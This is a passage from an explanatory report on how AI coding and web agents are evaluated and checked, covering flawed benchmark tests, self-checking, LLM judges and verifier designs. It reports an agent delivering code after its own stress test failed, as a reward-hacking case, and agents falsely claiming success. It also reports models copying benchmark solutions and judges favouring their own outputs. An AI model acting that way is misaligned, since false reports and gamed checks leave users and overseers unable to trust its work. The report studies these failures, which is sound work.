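In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138.

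In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required solutions to match details of the original fix. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests even run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, the original fix to a function in the mathematics library SymPy resolved three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one.

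OpenAI selected hard problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed, more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated.

Flawed tests also change what a pass means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. So the pass depended at least partly on what the model had seen in training.

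OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by humans confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and the engineers confirmed 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

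*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set by one person, who judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than OpenAI's "broken", which also covers tasks whose tests are too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

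#### Wrong code that passes

A test suite can also be too easy to pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. The task was to change how a database tool passes a password to another program, using a method that accepts only text. The original fix converts the password to text first. The tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

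Yu and colleagues built a system to find such gaps. A language model first writes extra tests. The system then looks for lines of code related to the fix that no test runs, and the model writes tests for those too. Next, the model writes versions of the correct fix that are subtly wrong but still pass, and adds tests to catch them. If the new tests reject a version that behaves the same as the correct fix, the model loosens them.

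The system strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues then rechecked 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

If all those rejections were right, the original tests had a precision of about 80%, but some may have been wrong. The Django request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention passwords stored as numbers, so the new test arguably checks something nobody asked for, which is the fault OpenAI found in SymPy's test. Models also judged which altered fixes were really wrong.

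Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early agent, of which 12.75% were wrong but passed. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, found 169 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. These figures come from different agents and methods, so they don't give a single error rate, but they all show that a noticeable share of passing patches is wrong.

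#### What maintainers would merge

The developers who look after a project (its maintainers) apply a broader standard than its tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches and say whether they would accept them. METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted in the past, and did not tell them which patches came from an AI.

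The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their judgment is noisy. METR corrected for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this correction, the agents' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after feedback. The 24-point gap is therefore between passing tests and producing code that a project would use as it stands, and errors that the tests missed explain only part of it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

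METR also looked for correct code that the tests reject, and found it in 1 of 27 problems. That rate is lower than the 16% in OpenAI's audit, but the sample is so small that the result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

### A matrix that the tests missed

Sun and colleagues describe a case in which one can see exactly how wrong code passed. The task comes from Terminal-Bench. The agent has to write code that takes a square matrix A, at most 10×10, and returns an eigenvalue λ with its eigenvector v, meaning a nonzero vector for which

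Av = λv.

λ must be the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, and the code must run faster than a reference version that uses NumPy, a standard numerical library. The task prints the condition for success: a NumPy function must find the two sides of the equation equal to within a small tolerance.

The agent wrote a shortcut for 2×2 matrices. If the rows of the matrix are (a, b) and (c, d), the shortcut solves a quadratic equation for λ and, whenever b is not zero, builds the eigenvector as

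v = (b, λ − a).

On paper this is correct. The first row gives ab + b(λ − a) = λb, as it should, and the second row works out because λ solves the quadratic. But a computer stores these numbers to only about 16 significant digits. The verifier that Sun and colleagues built tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the rounding matters. Its approximate values are

a = b = −5.4 × 10²³, c = −0.53, d = 0.93.

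The true λ differs from a by about half a unit, but at this size neighbouring stored numbers are about 67 million apart. The computed λ therefore equals a exactly, so λ − a comes out as 0 and the scaled eigenvector as (−1, 0). The second entry of Av is then 0.53 but that of λv is 0, so the printed condition fails. In the correct eigenvector the second entry is about −10⁻²⁴, and multiplying it by λ gives the missing 0.53. NumPy's own routine satisfies the condition on the same matrix.

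The official tests missed the error because they check very few matrices. Both correctness tests reset the random number generator to the same starting point, so together they check just one matrix of each size from 2×2 to 10×10, all with entries of ordinary magnitude. A speed test generates 100 more matrices of each size but never checks the answers.

The agent tested its work more thoroughly than that, trying 500 random matrices of each size, and found no failures. If a share f of such matrices caused failures, the chance of 500 clean results would be (1 − f)⁵⁰⁰, which is below 5% once f exceeds about 0.6%. This is good evidence about the kind of matrices it sampled, but no evidence about matrices with entries of wildly different sizes. The agent later ran a stress test on matrices of that second kind, and the test reported a 2×2 failure. The agent delivered the shortcut anyway, and the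 benchmark gave it full marks.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The evidence shows that the code breaks the printed condition on a valid input and that the agent received a warning before it finished. It does not show that the agent knew what was in the official tests or wrote the shortcut to exploit them. The task required speed, and a closed formula is an obvious way to get it. The agent may have misread the stress test, lost track of it, or decided that such extreme matrices didn't matter.

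Reward hacking as defined earlier does not depend on the agent's motives, so this case counts if the task's author wanted the condition to hold for matrices like this one. A claim about intent would need more evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning about what the tests would miss, or repeated runs in which it fixes the shortcut only when it expects a test of extreme values.

### Machine-checked proofs

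Code that passes tests on many matrices might still fail on another, but a proof can cover all of them. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the claim in a formal language in which every term has an exact definition, then writes the proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Readers also need to confirm that the author has not added new axioms or left a placeholder where a step should be, since Lean permits both.

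The kernel establishes the formal statement, which may not be what anyone wanted to know. One could prove in Lean that the agent's formula gives an eigenvector for every 2×2 matrix in which b is not zero. The proof would be valid, but the code would still fail on the matrix above, because the theorem is about exact numbers and the program uses rounded ones. A useful theorem about the program would also have to describe the rounding.

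A small slip can even make a hard problem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved since it was posed in 1742, holds that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For each such n, a correct formal version is

there exist p and q such that p is prime, q is prime, and n = p + q.

Suppose someone writes this instead:

there exist p and q such that, if p and q are prime, then n = p + q.

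Now one can choose p = 4. Since 4 is not prime, the "if" condition is false, and in logic that makes the whole "if … then" statement true. Lean would accept this as a complete proof, but it proves nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with Lean proofs, need the same kind of scrutiny. If a manuscript's main theorem has a complete Lean proof, mathematicians don't have to check every step of the argument, but they still have to check that the formal statement, including every definition it relies on, matches the theorem the manuscript claims. This is easier when the definitions come from Lean's established library than when the author wrote new ones. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, someone still has to check the argument itself.

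## Can an agent check its own work?

For most requests, nobody has written a test suite or a target database, and the easiest checker to use is the model that did the work. "Self-checking" can mean several procedures, and only some of them give the model new information.

### Four kinds of self-checking

The simplest check is to ask the model, in the same conversation, to reread its answer and look for mistakes. This can catch an arithmetic error, but it adds no facts about the task, and the model also rereads the reasoning behind the answer, including any false assumptions.

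A developer can instead open a fresh conversation and show the same model only the task and the finished answer. This keeps the earlier reasoning from influencing the verdict, but it adds no new information. If the model interpreted "buy it" as "put it in the basket" the first time, it will probably do so again.

Another option is to run the model several times and keep the most common answer. This *majority voting* measures how consistently the model reaches an answer, not whether the answer is right. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, independently on each try, the majority of five tries is right about 68% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, that falls to about 32%. Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare. If the task is to book a flight, each run needs its own copy of the booking system so that five runs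 don't make five real bookings.

Finally, an agent can write and run tests. This does bring in new information, because the result depends on what the code does, not on what the model expects it to do. An agent that looks up a refund after issuing it gets the same kind of evidence. But the agent chooses what to test and what to do about the result. The agent with the eigenvalue shortcut delivered its code even though one of its own tests had failed. And if an agent has misread the task, its tests will usually contain the same misreading.

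### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for self-checking rests on the idea that recognising a good answer is easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to give each point in a network one of n colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding a valid colouring can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass over the connections.

For many problems, an algorithm can check an answer more easily than it can find one, but a language model may not be running such an algorithm. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that if models mostly do something like retrieving text they have seen, the complexity of a problem is a poor guide to how well they can check it. Some questions also have no easy check. To confirm a date of birth from memory, one has to know the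 date. An agent can confirm with one query that a flight is booked, but to confirm that it was the cheapest, it may have to repeat the whole search.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage with the *generation-verification gap*. In its simplest form, where the model accepts or rejects each answer, this is

gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers.

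Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and then checks them itself, passing 30 of the 40 correct runs and 20 of the 60 failed ones. Of the 50 runs it accepts, 30 are correct, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the agent misses more of its own mistakes, and passes 45 failed runs along with the same 30 correct ones, accuracy among the 75 accepted runs is still 40%. The gap is then zero, even though the agent rejected 15 failed runs. Filtering raises accuracy only if the agent passes correct runs at a higher rate than failed ones.

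A gap calculated over a mixture of tasks can overstate the benefit of trying again. Suppose an agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60. A perfect check raises accuracy from 40% across all answers to 100% among accepted ones, a gap of 60 points, but rerunning the rejected tasks solves none of them. Song and colleagues avoid this by sampling 128 answers to each question and filtering within each set.

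The tested models had not yet been through post-training. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of a set of factual questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed this by less than 0.3 points. On small sudoku puzzles, its accuracy was 8.8%, and filtering raised it by 17 points. Filtering barely changed the accuracy of the three smaller Qwen-2 models on the same puzzles, although a filled-in sudoku grid is easy to check by rule. A particular model may therefore be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle.

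### The early experiments

In 2023, several papers reported that language models improved their answers by criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without that help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again.

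When the correct answers were used to decide when GPT-3.5 should stop revising, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without them, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one review. Stopping at the right answer helps a lot on a multiple-choice test, because a model that merely avoids repeating rejected options will eventually reach the right one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two reviews, and GPT-4, tested on a sample of 200 problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

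Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from instructions that appeared only in the review prompt. On one constrained writing task, the model scored 81.8% when those instructions were in the first prompt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

Majority voting did better than debate between copies of the same model. A version of GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the GSM8K problems in one try and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine answers. Three copies of the model that debated each other, also producing nine responses in all, solved 83.0%.

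Stechly and colleagues tested the fresh-conversation form of self-checking. They had GPT-4 propose a solution, then asked it in a separate query whether the solution was correct. If it answered no, they added its criticism to the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with the same loop using an exact checking program that reported only whether the solution was right. Each task had 100 problems.

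| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks | Most common of 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 36% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 14% |
| Plan moves to rearrange blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 42% |
| The same, with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 10% | 4% |

Self-checking helped on one task out of four. A separate test of 500 proposed colourings shows why it didn't help with graph colouring. GPT-4 passed 5 of the 118 correct colourings (about 4%) and 25 of the 382 wrong ones (about 7%), so filtering by its verdicts can't raise accuracy. Voting helped little on any of the tasks, probably because each problem has many valid solutions, so correct answers rarely match.

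The criticism itself hardly mattered. GPT-4 solved 40% of the colouring questions when it answered each one up to 15 times without feedback and the program picked out any correct answer, about the same as with feedback. The gain came from having several guesses and a reliable way to recognise a correct one.

### Reasoning models

Both of those studies used older models that were not trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models, including some with this training, on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, puzzles and general knowledge. Each model solved the problems and also judged answers from itself, from other models in its family (such as Qwen3 models of other sizes), and from other families. They then compared the gains from filtering answers in each case.

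Gains were smallest when models checked their own work and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or their own family. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle. Song and colleagues had found that the gain from checking shrinks as the model producing the answers gets stronger, even when the checker stays the same.

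Lu and colleagues suggest another reason. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of the Qwen3 outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek outputs, but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a model already checks its work while solving a problem, a second check has fewer mistakes to find. Some of the benefit of checking is then already in the first answer, so a small gap doesn't mean that reasoning models are bad at checking. However, the phrase count doesn't establish how often those checks caught a mistake.

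Voting can still help reasoning models. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats the majority vote as a kind of verifier and reports a positive gap on three test datasets.

These results are for single answers from models with at most 72 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the strongest current agents. However, one experiment with a coding agent found a similar result. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that chose among three of its own proposed actions at every step. The agent solved 75.27% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 75.47% without the checking, and cost 3.35 times as much.

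### Why the checker repeats the mistake

A model that gets a fact wrong or misreads the task when it answers a question will usually make the same mistake when it checks the answer. For example, an agent that treats hockey's Western Conference as having only a Central Division will find nothing wrong with an answer that leaves out the Pacific Division. More reasoning won't help unless it leads the agent to look at the league table.

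Models also tend to favour their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose the better of two summaries, one of them their own. When two of these models compared the same pairs, each tended to rate its own summary higher than the other model did, so the preference can't come only from differences in quality.

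GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own writing, their preference for it rose and fell roughly in proportion. When the researchers swapped the labels saying who had written each summary, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary falsely labelled as theirs on one of the two news collections, but the swap made no clear difference on the other. The models were judging style and quality, so these results don't show how often a model would pass its own failed run as correct.

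Using a different model as the checker should avoid a preference for one's own text, but two models can still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in mistakes on multiple-choice questions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, and rises when two models choose the same wrong options.

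Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble each other and deserve high marks. But after controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For instance, a Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

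Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If that trend has continued, replacing a self-check with a check by another company's model removes fewer shared errors than it once did. The evidence is a correlation on multiple-choice questions, and the pattern may differ for agents. Lu and colleagues still found the largest gains when the checking model came from a different family, so a different model seems to be the better choice when one is available.

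### When agents wrongly claim success

An agent often judges its own work in its closing message. In Advani's customer-service runs, at least 36% of the failures across all three domains ended with a message claiming success, which is a false positive if the message is treated as a self-check. Advani's phrase matching couldn't classify the closing message in another 21% of the failures.

The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Advani read some of the Qwen model's reasoning and found that it tended to argue that the requested action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. So long reasoning doesn't guarantee a real check, though this is one model on one benchmark. In the AppWorld runs, false claims were more common among failures on easy tasks (88%) than on hard ones (70%).

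Advani also tested whether separate judges could catch these claims. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, read about 95 runs with a false claim and 105 runs that had succeeded. Advani tried five prompts, which gave the judge the whole run, the run without its closing message, a checklist, only the user's requests and the tool outputs, or instructions to review the run step by step. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached an AUROC of 0.640. Adding the benchmark's full task specification gave it 0.632.

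Confident wording partly explains the judges' difficulty. Three of the judges gave failed runs a markedly lower failure score when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. But removing the closing message raised Claude's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640 and left GPT-4o at 0.521, so the judges had trouble even without it. They read the text of the run but never queried the database. A judge that could check the database for the refund might do much better.

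The AppWorld version of this test is weaker evidence. The judges scored at most 0.54 there, but the test compared runs that falsely claimed success with runs that admitted failure. All of these runs had failed, so a perfect judge would reject every one and score exactly 0.5.

A much simpler program did better on the customer-service runs. Advani trained it on labelled runs to spot false claims from the frequency of words and word pairs, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. But it depends heavily on the domain's vocabulary. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70.

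Advani reports that a company that reviewed the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false claims with this program but only 13% with the best judge. These results aren't directly comparable, because the published recall and precision figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the program's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. On the judge's set, even a perfect checker could catch only about 22% of the false claims by flagging 10% of the runs. The program also has a higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on this mix, but its lead on that measure is smaller. Half of the runs the program flagged at the 10% level were false alarms.

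A judge can fail in the opposite direction too. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B, a smaller open model, to judge 660 customer-service runs. In most of them, the agent had given up and handed the user to a human. The judge called 99% of the runs failures, and even ranking them by its confidence gave an AUROC of only 0.433. A successful run can also end with a polite handover, which looks the same as giving up to a judge that can't see the database.

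## How can a separate model check a run without special training?

The judges in Advani's tests read the record of a run and gave a verdict in one go, and even the best of them did only modestly better than chance. General models can do better if a developer splits the question into narrow ones about specific evidence, extracts a finer score than the one the model prints, or lets the model open files and run programs to see what the agent left behind.

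### Judging a run from screenshots

*WebVoyager* (2024) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, as a simple judge for web agents. GPT-4V received the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. It did not receive the full list of the agent's actions, and the agent's answer could be false.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents WebJudge, a judge designed to avoid these problems. It first lists the key points of the task, such as a restaurant's required location and rating. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant. Finally, it gives a verdict based on the task, the key points, those screenshots and the agent's actions. WebJudge ignores the agent's closing answer, partly because Xue and colleagues found that such answers often contain invented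 claims.

WebJudge agreed with human labels about 85% of the time. But because it ignores the agent's answer, it can miss errors when the answer is what the user wanted. In the image-captioning example, the agent opened the right page but reported the wrong number, so the screenshots alone don't reveal the error.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges against expert labels and found that none reached 70% precision. The best, based on GPT-4o, got 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. The benchmarks' own fixed rules had 83.8% precision but passed only 55.9% of the correct runs, compared with 83.1% for the GPT-4o judge.

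About 27% of the runs in the whole collection succeeded. At that rate, the GPT-4o judge's figures imply that it passed roughly 13% of the failed runs. Because there were many more failed runs than successful ones, those mistakes were enough to lower its precision to 70%.

The judges did much worse at spotting side effects. When a judge based on the smaller GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was wrong at least 92% of the time. Giving it more information didn't reliably help. When it judged a run successful, it was right 64.5% of the time with the final screenshot and 62.1% of the time with both the screenshot and a text description of the page. These models are now old, but the result suggests that judges given more evidence still need help finding the relevant parts.

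### A rubric and evidence for each criterion

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for browser agents, breaks the verdict into many smaller judgments. It first writes a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, one model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and with the run in its input, the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.

Rubrics can also be too demanding. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric awarded points for ticket prices and web links, which the user had not asked for, and the run failed with 5 points out of 9. The improved rubric dropped these criteria, and the same run passed with 5 out of 6.

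Another rule is that an agent loses points only once for the same mistake. One agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for the next step, because it did look up Timberlake's net worth. The rule makes the process score more informative, but the outcome is still a failure because the user got the wrong man's net worth.

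Next, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. The rubric for the face-wash errand has three criteria: identify the product that the magazines recommend, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the final transaction. One screenshot from the middle of the run scored 10 for the first criterion and 0 for the other two. The last screenshot scored 0, 6 and 10, in the same order. For each criterion, the verifier keeps only the few most relevant screenshots, preferring later ones when scores tie, and extracts the evidence from each. A page that appeared briefly at step 9 can therefore still be used as evidence, and the model never has to search through all the screenshots at once.

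The verifier then scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and actions and once with the screenshots. If the two scores differ, the screenshots take precedence. In the face-wash run, this revealed that the agent had miscopied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron", and the agent lost a point.

A separate step looks for side effects that could not have been foreseen when the rubric was written, such as the unrequested coolant sensor in the shopping cart. The verifier then judges the outcome as a separate yes-or-no question and writes a report that locates each mistake. The whole check takes 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

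### How often the Universal Verifier is wrong

Rosset and colleagues compared the three designs on 140 runs that their own experts had labelled. They also ran the two older judges with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses, and ran the Universal Verifier with older models.

| Design | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
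| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the design, not the model. The table supports this for overall agreement, since the Universal Verifier always has a higher kappa than the older judge when both use the same model. But the near-zero false positive rate also depends on GPT-5.2, which makes every design stricter. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of failed runs. With GPT-5.2, the design mainly reduces false rejections, from 57% of correct runs with WebJudge to 32% with the Universal Verifier.

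Even so, the verifier rejects about one correct run in three. That may be acceptable when a developer is collecting successful runs as training examples and can do without some of them. It is a bigger problem when the aim is to measure how good an agent is.

The 0.01 false positive rate is also less certain than it looks. The published rates imply that only about 59 of the 140 runs were failures. Even if the verifier passed none of them, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. More importantly, the developers used the same 140 runs to improve the verifier. The lead author checked 32 versions against human labels over three weeks, so some of the agreement may come from fitting the rules to these particular runs.

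The 106 runs labelled by outside annotators are a better test in this respect, but the result depends on which labels are used. The Universal Verifier wrongly passed 5% of failed runs and wrongly rejected 62% of correct ones when measured against the labels annotators gave before seeing its verdict. These figures were 4% and 35% with the labels they gave afterwards. The comparison with WebVoyager and WebJudge on these runs uses the later labels, which favours the Universal Verifier.

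An agent's measured success rate can depend greatly on the judge. On WebVoyager's tasks, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably in between, since the older judge passes many failures and the newer one rejects many successes.

The Universal Verifier needs no training, but building it took a lot of human work, including writing about 2,000 lines of prompts. Rosset and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could write these prompts, given the design principles and the existing code. After about a day, its prompts reached a kappa of around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the human expert's. Claude Code mostly adjusted thresholds and wording for individual cases, while the expert drew general rules from them, such as separating nitpicks from critical failures.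 It did find further improvements when it started from the expert's prompts, but small gains like these are hard to interpret because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across repeated runs of the same prompts.

### Reading a finer score

A yes-or-no verdict is little help in choosing among five runs that all pass. A developer could ask the judge for a score from 1 to 5 instead, but good and bad runs often get the same number.

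*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets more information out of the same judgment by using the probability that a language model assigns to every possible score before it prints one. An ordinary judge keeps only the printed score. Suppose a model gives one run a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4, and gives another run 90% and 10%. A judge that prints the most likely score gives both runs a 5. Their expected scores are 4.55 and 4.9, so the second run ranks higher.

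The full formula averages these expected scores:

R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ p(v | x, c, τ) φ(v), summed over C criteria, K repetitions and G possible scores.

Here x is the task, τ is the run, c is a criterion, p is the probability the model assigns to the score v, and φ(v) is the numeric value of v. The model reads two runs side by side and scores each.

The formula has three settings that a developer can increase. Kwok and colleagues tested each one with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, measuring how often the method scored a successful run above a failed run on the same Terminal-Bench task.

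- Going from the coarsest scale to one with G = 20 levels raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- Scoring each pair K = 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Repetition averages out random variation but not a mistake that the model makes every time, so the gains shrink as K grows.
- Using C = 3 criteria raised it to 78.3%, from between 75.2% and 76.4% for any one of them alone. The criteria ask whether the run meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

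One Terminal-Bench task shows what the finer score changes. The agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed run, it gave up waiting and produced the reference result from a copy of the database with added indexes. The added indexes can change the order of tied rows, and the query keeps only the first 500 rows, so this comparison did not show that the new query was correct on the original database.

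The verifier's written reasoning included this, but often as a minor point. In 100 trials with a 1–5 scale, the printed scores favoured the correct run 12 times and tied 88 times. Expected scores on the same scale favoured the correct run 69 times and the failed run 31 times. With a 20-level scale, the split was 77 to 23. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have picked the correct run about 56 times in total, so the score probabilities contained useful information. But using expected scores also turned many ties into mistakes that looked confident.

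### Choosing among several runs

Comparing every pair of runs takes a lot of computation, since 20 runs make 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues use a shorter tournament that arranges the runs in a random circle and compares each with its two neighbours. Every run appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels any tendency of the model to favour one position. The method then takes the leaders as reference runs and compares the others only with them. In a test with 20 runs per task, using three reference runs gave a success rate of 66.2% with 4,723 comparisons, while comparing all pairs gave 67.4% with 13,111. Choosing a run at random would have given 52.6%.

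The main results used three or five runs per task.

| Benchmark | Average single run | Run chosen by the method | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, the method gained about 38% of what a perfect verifier would have gained, and on SWE-bench Verified about 25%. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so its gain amounts to about three tasks. The SWE-bench runs came from three models. The best of them solved 76.8% of the tasks by itself, and the method improved on that by 1.4 percentage points. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated patient records, the method raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

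The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide for their strongest models. Kwok and colleagues propose a workaround in which GPT-5.5 writes an analysis of the two runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads it and supplies the score. This picked the successful run in 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 wrote the scores itself. But GPT-5.5 gave both runs the same score in 10.9% of pairs, which counted as misses. Breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 80.4%, so the workaround seems to add little beyond breaking ties.

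Kwok and colleagues also suggest watching the score while an agent works, as a sign of progress. The score tends to rise over a successful run, and its rank correlation with step number is 0.85. But the correlation is 0.77 for failed runs, so a rising score is weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

Even with the finer score, the model still only reads the record. If the record doesn't show whether a file is correct, the model can't determine that by using a 20-level scale. A developer also can't tell from the score what the model checked. When Sun and colleagues applied the method to 180 runs with a different model, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55.

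### Checking what the agent left behind

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun and colleagues let a verifier model inspect the result of a finished run. They repeat the run's commands in a fresh copy of the task's environment and save the final state, so the verifier can open the files and run the programs. This works for command-line tasks in a sealed environment. It would be much harder for the face-wash errand, because nobody can copy Amazon and repeating the agent's clicks might place an order.

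The work is divided among six roles, all played by language models, and an ordinary program combines their results.

One model first turns the run into *claims*. Some claims state that a recorded action took place, some are steps in the agent's argument, and the final claim is that the agent delivered what the task required. The model writes these claims before anyone runs a check, so the results can't influence which claims it includes.

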